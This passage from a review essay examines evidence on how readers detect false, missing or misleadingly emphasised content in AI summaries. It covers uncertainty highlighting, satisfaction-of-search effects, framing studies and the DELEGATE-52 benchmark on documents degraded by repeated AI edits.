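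The experiment shows that correct reasoning doesn't reliably expose a false conclusion. It didn't test whether the reasoning makes the conclusion harder to reject, because no participants saw the same conclusions without it. Findings from Irons and colleagues hint that it might. Their participants found lists and summaries harder to judge than single-fact answers, and the AI explanations impaired their judgments most on those harder answers. Some of the false summaries were partly true. One kept the real subject of an article, feeding predators so that they leave the nests of a rare grouse alone, but changed the result.

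Overreliance is also harder to measure when an answer is partly right and partly wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes fact-checking tools that show people search results, evidence or a verdict. The experimenters classed the help as wrong whenever the model's verdict was wrong, although the evidence beside it could still be correct and useful. They acknowledge that judging every intermediate step would measure overreliance more accurately. The same difficulty would arise in determining what Friedman's participants relied on, because they saw sound reasoning with a false conclusion.

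A long run of sound answers may also lead people to miss a wrong one, though the best evidence for this is an analogy with visual search, where people miss targets more often when they are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Biro and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their simulation, where 14 of the 18 drafts were sound.

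If the analogy holds, most experiments overstate how well people catch errors in practice. Faults appeared in 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of Irons's answers and 47% of Friedman's. Asgari and colleagues' figures for clinical notes work out to only one unsupported sentence in 68, or one for every two or three notes. Nobody knows whether readers' watchfulness depends on the frequency of errors per sentence or per document.

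Researchers could test this directly with the contract example by showing some managers the false 30-day notice period on its own and others the same false term among nine correct ones, with equal time per term. If the second group caught the error less often, the difference would be the effect of the correct terms around it. Researchers could then vary how many correct summaries each manager had read beforehand.

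### Highlights and uncertainty marks

An obvious remedy is to show readers where to look. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes an early field experiment on this by the consulting firm Accenture and MIT. In the experiment, 140 of Accenture's research staff had 70 hours to write two company summaries from ChatGPT's output. Orange highlights marked statements that might be untrue, blue marked material from the prompt that the answer had left out, and purple marked text that matched the prompt or reference sources. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a third saw none.

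*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that the full set of highlights helped people detect both errors and omissions but slowed them down, and that orange and blue highlights alone gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, written by the experimenters for MIT Sloan Management Review, likewise reports better accuracy without significantly more time. Chakraborty, an Accenture executive, gives no detection rates, so this account supports the direction of the effect but not its size. It also doesn't show whether the highlights helped more with false or with missing content.

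Separate colours for the two faults are a sensible design, but the blue highlight can show only what the user put in the prompt. If the manager had asked about liability, the highlight would have shown that the contract summary left it out. The manager had never thought of automatic renewal, so the highlight could not have shown that it was missing.

Chakraborty also argues that the staff overestimated their ability to spot errors, because all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the types of error to look for. These answers don't show overestimation, because the staff weren't asked how many errors they thought they had caught.

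Later experiments with finer marks have been less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the answer's links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty marks, and the others saw one of three kinds:

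- Output level: a single bar for the whole answer, based on the model's own estimate of its confidence.
- Relation level: a diagram of the main claim with the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score.
- Token level: red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Uncertainty marks | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
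|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.9 |
| Output level | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.6 |
| Relation level | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.9 |
| Token level | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.0 |

None of the marks significantly improved the accuracy of people's decisions. Token-level shading raised agreement with both right and wrong answers by about six points. People who saw the diagram checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people without marks. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without looking elsewhere. Relying on it would be reasonable if its scores were accurate, but models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

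Token-level shading has a more basic weakness: it measures how likely the model was to write a word, and a model can be very likely to write a false one. A word's uncertainty is one minus its probability, so if a model wrongly wrote "30" as the notice period with a probability of 95%, the number would have an uncertainty of 5% and almost no colour. Shading also cannot mark missing content, and neither can the code-highlighting tools in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*.

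Each of the three kinds of mark relied on a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the comparison between them isn't clean. A better estimate at any level of detail might have helped. The experiment is better evidence about the marks models now produce than about the ideal amount of detail.

Splitting up advice in another way had a similar effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is a preregistered experiment on AI advice that combines more than one kind of data. Its interfaces showed the parts of the advice in different amounts of detail, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice with the first interface and 77.4% with the fourth, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Discrimination was about 0.3 with the first interface and 0.4 with the fourth.

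People still made more good decisions with the fourth interface, because the advice was usually right. Weighting the rates by how often the AI was right gives 66.9% appropriate decisions, compared with 61.8%. If the rates stayed the same, the fourth interface would remain better as long as the AI was right more than about 47% of the time. That would benefit a company that mainly wants good decisions on average, but a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes would be worse off.

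Giving people the source seems more promising. In Irons's experiment, people given the matching paragraphs caught about as many errors as those given the full article, and in less time, although they also rejected more correct answers. After its pilot, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the clinical note it came from, and Becker's Hospital Review reports plans for a randomised trial of the tool. Links help only if people open them, and they don't help people notice a missing fact. Chanda and colleagues also found that physicians can misread a source as supporting a wrong answer.

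### Stopping after the first fault

In the contract example, once the manager noticed the missing liability limit, they may have felt that they had checked the rest of the summary too. Experiments on generated text haven't tested this effect directly. Each answer in Friedman's study had at most one planted error, and Irons's participants could not stop early because they had to give a verdict on every answer. Some physicians in Biro's simulation edited a reply but left the fault in it. This fits the idea, but they may never have suspected the fault.

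An analogous error occurs in radiology, where radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss a second. This is known as satisfaction of search, because the original explanation, from the 1960s, was that they feel satisfied and stop looking. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, researchers first tested this explanation about 30 years later and found that radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one.

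*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found stronger evidence of early stopping. Participants looked for faint, half-transparent faces in photographs of forests, spending an average of 30 seconds on each picture. Each test picture had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both, so any drop in detection of the hard face when the easy one was also present had to come from the easy face. Both 60 members of the public and a smaller group of working radiologists found the hard face less often when the easy one was present. The drop was larger among people who stopped searching sooner after finding the easy face.

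Early stopping probably doesn't fully explain why people miss a second abnormality after finding the first. The first find may also lead them to look for others like it, or use up attention they need to find the second. All three explanations could apply to a written answer. A reader who has corrected a wrong number might stop there, or might keep looking for wrong numbers and overlook a missing clause. Working out the correction could also leave less time to check the rest.

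The analogy with radiology has limits. A reader usually goes through a text in order, while a radiologist searches an image for targets in unknown places. A false statement can also give a reader reason to distrust the model that wrote it, while an abnormality gives a radiologist no reason to distrust the scan. Participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues valued a tool less after seeing more of its errors, so a reader who finds one error might check the rest more carefully.

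Hollingworth's design would work for summaries. One version of the supplier's contract summary would contain only an obvious error, such as a wrong company name, a second would only omit the renewal term, and a third would do both. If managers noticed the omission less often in the third version than in the second, finding the obvious error would have kept some of them from finding the omission. If they noticed it more often, the suspicion raised by the obvious error would have outweighed that effect.

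The result would matter for scoring as well as training, because a manager's response to one fault may depend on whether they have already found another. The manager's omission rate of 1 of 2 could then result from the order in which the faults were discovered. Two studies with the same kinds of fault could report different detection rates only because one planted more faults per answer, so researchers would need to report how many faults each answer contained and which ones people found first.

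## Is misleading emphasis or framing an error of its own kind?

The contract summary's treatment of the price cap is an error of emphasis, in which the weight or order of true statements makes something look more or less important than it is. In an error of framing, the answer sets up the question in a way that steers what the reader considers, even if each statement is true. Both are faults in the answer, but it is less clear whether a reader misled by one makes an omission error, a commission error or neither.

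Many faults that people describe as misleading emphasis are really false or missing content, so it helps to separate those cases first.

| Fault | Example | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Changed degree | A "severe" illness becomes "moderate" | False content |
| Dropped qualification | A decision appears without the condition attached to it | Missing content |
| Widened claim | A result from a 26-week trial becomes a general statement | False or missing content |
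| Misleading order or frame | The price cap comes first and its expiry last | Neither |

### A changed degree

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried a tool that used GPT-4 to summarise notes from patients' records. The physicians rated 208 summaries and commented on 147 of them, and two reviewers sorted the comments by topic.

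One physician commented on the summary for a patient with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. According to the physician, the cardiology note called the stenosis severe, but the summary called it moderate. The paper's discussion section reverses this, saying that "severe" replaced "moderate". The physician's comment is the more direct account, so the summary probably understated the disease.

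A doctor who wrongly believes the stenosis is moderate may delay a referral for surgery, while one who wrongly believes it is severe may make an unnecessary referral. In both cases the summary contradicts the note, so the error is false content. A physician who accepts the summary without opening the note makes a commission error, even if a serious problem goes untreated as a result.

This case is easy to classify because cardiologists grade stenosis by measurement, so a heart scan can show which word is right. If a summary of a sales report changed "disappointing" to "weak", no measurement could show whether it had changed the degree. Changes of degree amount to false content only where the words have agreed meanings.

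The physician reviewers made 46 remarks about missing information and 5 about false information, a ratio of about nine to one, the same as in Asgari and colleagues' per-note figures for clinical notes. Kahl and colleagues call these errors of omission and commission, referring to the tool's errors, not the physicians'. The physicians volunteered their comments and did not audit the summaries, so the counts include only what they happened to notice. Missing information is harder to notice, so the true ratio could be higher. The tool was also limited to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, for the notes and the summary together, and newer models can read far more.

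Another 25 remarks described summaries as irrelevant, too long or repetitive. One physician, looking for information relevant to a colonoscopy, got a list that included bunions and chicken pox. The list may have been entirely accurate, so the physician was objecting to what it emphasized. Such complaints were five times as common as complaints about false information, but they exclude cases where a summary misled a physician about what mattered, because the physician would not have noticed the problem.

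### A dropped qualification

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a checklist for judging whether a summary is faithful to a conversation. One item is whether the summary leaves out something whose absence makes a stated claim misleading. Its examples are a decision reported without the condition it depended on and an outcome reported without its later reversal.

A scorer can point to the missing condition in the source, so this is missing content. As with the database instruction that lost its condition, scorers would need a rule for choosing between omission and commission, but not a third category.

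Summaries seem especially likely to lose qualifications. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) split the discussion sections of 300 quarterly company filings into single facts and labelled each as a headline result, context that qualifies a result, or routine text. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in one-step AI summaries. The loss was much smaller for transcripts of investor calls, which are shorter, so more of their facts fit into a summary of the same length.

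### A claim widened beyond its evidence

A trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, found that either of two once-weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. An AI summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts.

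The study counted three kinds of change as widening a claim. A summary could omit the quantity or group a result applied to, change the result from past to present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation. The most cited result, that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, is the difference in percentage points between their summaries and the original abstracts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim, compared with 46 to 93 of the summaries by these three models, depending on the model and the prompt. For Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points.

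AI summaries written under an instruction to avoid inaccuracies had about twice the odds of containing a broad claim as summaries written without it. In a separate test on full medical articles, AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing one as expert summaries of the same articles. Peters and Chin-Yee collected the last of these summaries in March 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

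The measure is also stricter than a reader would be. Under every prompt, for the four older models with a detailed breakdown, the number of summaries that widened a claim equals the number that changed a result from the past tense to the present. One summary changed the finding that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats to say that it "does not significantly increase" them. The new claim is broader in principle, but the difference would change hardly anyone's coffee drinking.

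The error in the dulaglutide summary is more serious, and it fits the existing categories. A scorer comparing the summary with the source can record an omission, because it left out the dose and duration, or a commission, because the trial did not support the general claim.

This assumes that the source itself is reliable. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used an AI model to rate the strength of claims in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in discussion sections. A summary could therefore match the abstract exactly and still overstate what the article supports. Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts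 after AI writing tools spread.

### How often do answers shift the emphasis?

Published rates of slanted summaries depend heavily on what the researchers counted. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases and favoured its early part in 10.12%.

An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), has lower averages but shows how the measure works. A model labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and any mismatch counted as a change of framing. For Amazon reviews, 14.5% to 34.5% of summaries had a different label from their source, depending on the model that wrote them. Only 1.6% to 4.0% switched between positive and negative. The most common change was from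 positive to neutral, which could happen simply because a summary leaves out a reviewer's enthusiasm.

Hotel summaries seem to err in the other direction. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, and the gap was widest for poorly rated hotels and those with few reviews. Part of the gap may come from the scoring software, which adds up the positive and negative words in a text, so a summary that fairly combined many mild compliments could score higher than most of the individual reviews.

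In an audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy issues in 20% (EBU, 2025). The full report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), covers context and editorialising in separate sections from accuracy.

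The 45% includes answers with bad links as well as answers with slanted accounts, so it is not a rate of distorted news, though it is sometimes quoted as one. If every serious sourcing problem counted as a significant issue, 14% of answers had a significant issue but no serious sourcing problem. At most, those 14% could have been faulty only in emphasis, and some of them must have been inaccurate instead.

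### Does slanted but accurate text change what people think?

None of these audits shows that readers were misled. Alessa and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 84% of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the reviews. The article says summary readers were 32% more likely to say so, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely. The researchers chose examples in which the framing changed drastically, such as from negative to positive. A summary that makes a negative review sound positive has probably left out the criticism, so the experiment is better evidence about missing content than about emphasis.

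Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came closer to isolating the effect of emphasis. They showed 2,004 people a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some participants also saw an AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries used only information from these results, so people without a summary had the same information.

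Compared with no summary, the benefit summary made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale and the harm summary made them 0.40 points less favourable, both small to moderate effects. The harm summary also affected what people said they would do and which policies they supported, but the benefit summary had no significant effect on either. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one.

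Some of the search results were factually wrong, and the summaries repeated the errors. The summaries also left out half of the argument, but that half was elsewhere on the page, so participants who saw a summary did not lack information. The summaries changed which part of the information participants saw twice, including once in a prominent box.

Order matters too. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend. After reading the seller's description, half saw an AI summary of customer reviews before the reviews themselves, and half saw it afterwards. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after every step. The table, calculated from the study's regression, shows how far the summary moved participants' attitudes in the summary's direction.

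| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |

The same summary had about twice the effect when people read it first. The reviews had a similar effect in either position and could overturn an impression created by the summary. People said they found the reviews more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. The experimenters reversed the judgements in some summaries by hand, changing "fast" autofocus to "slow", for example. The experiment therefore shows that it matters when people read a summary, but it doesn't show how the order within an accurate answer affects them.

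Evidence from real purchases is weaker. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a nine-month experiment on an Asian car-sales site, where the average car cost about $62,000. Unlabelled summaries that gave only the positive points led to slightly more dealer appointments, apparently compared with summaries that gave both sides, but not to more purchases. Holtz, who commented on the study, said the main thing to improve was its statistical inference. If the result holds, buyers may correct for a slanted summary when they have a lot to lose and several chances to look again.

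Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' own attitudes. None of these experiments varied only the order or space given to each point in a complete and accurate text. That would be the cleanest test of emphasis, and the contract summary would make it easy to run. One group of managers would see the sentence about the price cap's expiry next to the cap, and another would see it at the end.

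### Emphasis has no single correct value

A reader can check a summary's statement that a notice period is 90 days against the contract, but the contract doesn't specify how much of the summary the notice period should take up. Lee and colleagues likewise argue that financial documents have no single correct summary, because different summaries can fairly select different evidence.

News summaries are a good example of the difficulty. Reporters usually put the most important facts first, so a good summary of a news article should resemble its opening. But Alessa and colleagues treat it as a sign of bias if a summary resembles the beginning of its source much more than the middle.

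Equal space is no better as a standard. The balance of four benefits and four harms on Xu's search pages is misleading for raw milk, because health authorities regard the risk of serious infection as much better established than the benefits. The summary that gave only harms may have left people with a more accurate view than the balanced pages did. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists emphasis as a form of bias separate from the selection of information, and defines it by the space, detail and prominence that arguments receive. A scorer using this definition still has to decide how much of each an argument deserves.

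The right emphasis also depends on the reader's purpose. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that AI summaries of legal cases included different material and favoured different sides depending on the role specified in the prompt. This would be a serious fault in a summary for a judge, but a defence lawyer preparing a case may want a summary that favours the defence. The paper accepts that some advocacy is legitimate and recommends that developers report how much summaries vary with the role.

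Experts may disagree even when they share a purpose. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), 21 emergency physicians compared one-sentence patient summaries by GPT-4o with those by the treating doctors, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's summary in 50 of 99 cases and the doctor's in 38, and called the rest a tie. Their comments often described the model's summaries as more inclusive and neutral, and the doctors' as richer in context but sometimes missing key details.

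Neutral phrasing still involves a choice of emphasis. If a patient arrives with chest pain, a sentence that gives a previous heart attack the same emphasis as an old knee operation is neutral but unhelpful. Only one physician reviewed each case, so the study can't show how often two reviewers would have agreed on the right emphasis.

### Judging emphasis by its effect on a decision

One way round the problem is to judge emphasis by its effects, without first deciding what the correct emphasis is. On this test, emphasis is wrong if it changes the decision of a competent reader who also has the full source. The change of tense in the coffee summary and the irrelevant bunions would not count as errors under this test unless they affected what someone did.

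The test's wording matters because a manager with the contract open beside the summary would probably see that the price cap expires. The emphasis would then pass the test even if it misled every manager who read only the summary. Xu and Wang's experiments show that a slanted summary can influence people even when they have the sources in front of them, but most people read summaries to avoid reading the source. A more useful version of the test compares the decisions of readers who have only the answer with those of readers who have only the source.

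Lee and colleagues ran this comparison with models as the readers. Two models rated the outlook for each company's shares as negative, neutral or positive, first from company filings and then from AI summaries about 4% as long.

| What the models read | Judgement changed, filings | Judgement changed, investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A simple summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
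| A summary prompted to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better supported of several summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The first row is essential because readers can change their minds without any summary. The simple summary changed judgements about 24 percentage points more often than rereading did. Human readers would probably be less consistent than these models, so a study with people would need a similar control. One changed decision also can't prove that an answer was slanted, so the test works only for averages over many readers or many answers.

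A summary can also weaken someone's confidence without changing their decision. Lee and colleagues measured this as the share of probability that moves between the options:

Shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each option)

Suppose a reader of the full filing gives the positive, neutral and negative outlooks probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. After the summary, the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. The shift is half the sum of the changes (20 + 10 + 10), or 20 points, although the positive outlook is still the most likely. The average shift was 15 points for simple summaries of filings and 5 for rereading.

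The test detects a bad answer but doesn't identify the fault, since a false number or a missing caveat can change a decision as easily as poor emphasis can. Lee and colleagues partly separated these causes by adding back the context that the summaries had dropped. This restored the original judgement in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of routine or random facts. Missing context therefore explains some of the changes, but most remained. Emphasis and chance may each explain some of the rest.

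The comparison also treats the decision made from the full source as correct. A person who reads a hundred pages may overlook a risk on page 80 that a good summary would put in its first line. Their decision would then differ from that of someone who read the summary, and the test would wrongly count this as the summary's error. To avoid this, researchers would need readers with enough time to study the source, or a panel that discussed the decision and agreed on it. This brings back some of the work of listing everything an answer should contain.

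Different models also slanted the same filings in different directions, with some summaries lowering the judgement of a company and others raising it. This suggests that readers could compare summaries from two models, since a difference in emphasis would show them that the emphasis was a choice. Merging summaries from two models reduced the rate of changed judgements on filings from 31.5% to 25.6%.

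### Precedents in accounting and securities law

Accountants use a version of the decision test. Under the international standard IAS 1, as amended from 2020, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors and lenders who use the accounts. The standard assumes readers who know something about business and study the accounts with care, like the competent reader in the decision test. Its threshold is lower, because nobody has to show that a decision changed, only that some influence could reasonably be expected.

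Omitting and misstating information correspond to missing and false content, and obscuring it comes close to an error of emphasis. The standard's examples of obscuring include using vague language, scattering information about one item through the accounts, and burying important facts under trivial ones. The colonoscopy summary that listed bunions and chicken pox had this last fault.

However, the standard counts information as obscured when its presentation affects readers in a similar way to omitting or misstating it. Accountants have a separate name for the fault but measure its harm by comparison with the other two. The same reasoning applies to the price cap, because a manager who overlooks the expiry in the last line ends up with the same false belief as one whose summary never mentioned it.

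US securities law instead separates half-truths from pure silence. Rule 10b-5(b), the federal rule on misleading statements, covers untrue statements and half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had not told them about a coming limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, which threatened its oil-storage business. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that pure silence is not enough for a claim under this provision, even if the company had a duty to disclose the information.

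The Court's distinction between half-truths and pure silence fits a summary that mentioned the price cap but left out its expiry, because dropping a qualification creates a half-truth. The missing renewal term looks more like pure silence, but the Court counts silence as pure only when the circumstances give it no particular meaning. In a summary presented as covering the main terms, leaving out renewal implies that it isn't one of them. The ruling is less helpful for errors of emphasis, because it concerned missing facts rather than facts in the wrong place.

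Consumer protection law may fit better. Quan and Shen suggest applying the US Federal Trade Commission's test for deception to AI review summaries. Under that test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material to their decision, even if no statement is false or missing. Quan and Shen's hotel study measured the summaries' tone but didn't test whether they misled any travellers.

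All three rules apply to the person or company responsible for a statement, and none classifies the mistake of the person who believed it. The accounting approach suggests that errors of emphasis are a third category of fault in answers, while the user's mistake could still be classed as omission or commission. For example, a manager who wrongly believes the cap is permanent has accepted a false implication, which is close to a commission error.

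This solution would require scorers to write down what each answer implied, and they would often disagree. The placement of the price cap has a fairly clear implication, but it is much less clear what false statement a reader accepts from a summary of sweetener research that covers only harms. Statement-level scoring was useful because anyone could compare a statement with the source, which isn't possible with implications.

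The usual checks also miss errors of emphasis. If the contract summary had covered all twelve terms correctly but still put the price cap's expiry last, a manager could have checked it against the contract and a list of required terms, found no errors, and still budgeted for a capped price in the second year.

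## Is the gradual degradation of accepted work an error of its own kind?

Checking a summary once doesn't protect someone who gives a model the same file to edit every month. Suppose the manager keeps a register of supplier contracts and regularly asks a model to sort it, split it by department, merge it again or convert the amounts to another currency. The manager approves every version. A year later, some notice periods are wrong and two suppliers have disappeared. This kind of degradation is damage that builds up in a document, and comparing the register with a copy of the original would reveal it.

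"Degradation" also describes work that ends up worse than the user would have produced alone. If the manager sends out a negotiating brief that a model drafted, it may be weaker than the one the manager would have written. There was no earlier brief that got worse, so the model's draft can only be compared with one the manager never wrote.

Gradual damage to a document could deserve its own category if it consisted of many losses, each too small for a user to notice or a scorer to count. It would then be reasonable to approve each change, but the losses together would ruin the document. Whether this happens depends on the size of the individual losses as well as their total.

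### How DELEGATE-52 works

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), from Microsoft Research, introduced DELEGATE-52, a test of how well models preserve documents that they edit repeatedly. The test covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, film subtitles and crystallography, with about six sets of materials for each. Each set contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't require.

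Scoring an edit normally requires someone to know what the correct result looks like. Laban and colleagues avoid this by using only edits that a second instruction can reverse. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, and a test on it can run as follows:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by type of expense.
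2. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original and gives a score from 0 to 1.
4. The merged ledger, including any errors, becomes the starting point for the next pair of edits.

Each pair is a round trip, and ten round trips make 20 interactions. A perfect model would return the original every time. Some edits destroy information, such as the order of a document's sections, so the instructions require the model to record the old order in a separate file.

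Each domain has its own comparison program. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect. General-purpose measures were much less reliable. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to judge how closely two versions matched, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores on the harder cases. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents looked like the originals. A manager skimming the register could easily make the same mistake.

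The original document also serves as the full list of what the result should contain, which a scorer of summaries usually lacks.

### The results for 19 models

All 19 models lost content, and the average loss after 20 interactions was 50%. The three best lost 25% on average. The table gives the percentage of the original that remained for six of the models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
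|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result works out to an average loss of about 2% per round trip (0.979¹⁰ ≈ 0.81), or roughly 1% per edit. Most models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 domains.

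Longer documents degraded more. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of the content of 1,000-token documents and 59.9% of the content of 10,000-token documents. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving it tools to read files, write files and run code lowered the score to 68.3%, although Laban and colleagues used a basic, unoptimised set-up.

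Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test as a stress test that does not measure user outcomes. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is fair. The note gives the loss for strong models as 19% to 34%, which matches the five best models in the results table.

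The test may also overstate how well the models perform, because a model that carries out only part of an edit has less to reverse. In a check of about 12,400 editing steps, models completed only part of the instruction in 16.7%. The program also scores only the end of each round trip, so it can't show whether an error came from the edit or its reversal.

The results measure damage against the original document, but they don't show whether the models did worse than people would have, because nobody asked people to perform the same edits. A clerk who split and merged a ledger ten times by hand would also make mistakes, and might lose more or less than 19%.

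### Most of the loss came from a few large failures

Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of all the loss to critical failures, which they define as single round trips that lower the score by at least 10 points. Their breakdown by model gives even higher shares, from 81% for GPT 5.4 to 97% for the weakest model. Most of the loss in individual runs therefore comes from large drops, even though the average scores fall smoothly, as if every edit did a little damage.

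| Model | Runs with a critical failure | Points lost per run | Points lost in critical failures | Critical loss per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 22.2 | 19.2 | about 50 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 49.7% | 30.9 | 26.6 | about 54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 55.2% | 32.7 | 26.4 | about 48 |

(The last column is the fourth divided by the second. Points lost per run exceed the final loss because scores sometimes recovered.)

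With Gemini, 62% of runs had no critical failure, and smaller losses averaged 3 points per run over all 20 interactions. The other 38% of runs lost about half the document. Few documents therefore lost close to the average of 19%.

Another experiment counts against gradual wear. Laban and colleagues repeated one edit and its reversal ten times and compared the result with ten round trips of varied edits. GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content with the repeated edit and 66.9% with the varied ones. If documents simply wore down with each round trip, the repeated edit should have done about as much damage as the varied ones. The varied edits seem to have done more damage because new kinds of task exposed new ways to fail.

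This weakens the case for a third category. Most of the damage happens at identifiable steps, and a user who approves one either accepts something false or overlooks something missing. If the manager approves a version of the register in which a quarter of the dates have changed, that approval is a commission error, and the year's damage is the sum of a few such errors.

A critical failure can still be hard to see. Converting a register at a slightly wrong exchange rate would make every amount in it wrong, but each one would look plausible. The 10-point threshold applies to the effect on the score, which may come from one glaring fault or from a hundred subtle ones in the same edit.

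Early checks would also falsely reassure the manager. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, compared with 38.1% by the tenth, so someone who inspected the first edit closely would usually find it sound. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20. A long series of good edits could make a reviewer less careful, as the run of correct diagnoses may have done in the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues.

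Repeated editing adds one difficulty that a single answer doesn't have, because an accepted error becomes part of the reference for later checks. Suppose the seventh edit corrupts a notice period and the manager saves the new version over the old one. If the manager then carefully compares the eighth version with the seventh, that entry will show no change. On Jovchevski and colleagues' account, the manager has only been misled at this point, since no contrary evidence was at hand. The mistake was approving the seventh version. Keeping the original and comparing every version with it would solve the problem, and scorers would need to follow the whole series of edits. Neither change requires a new category of error.

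### Deletion and corruption

Laban and colleagues also divided the loss into deletion, meaning items that disappeared, and corruption, meaning items that remained but were wrong:

Coverage = items in the edited document ÷ items in the original (at most 1)

Deletion = 1 − coverage

Corruption = coverage − score

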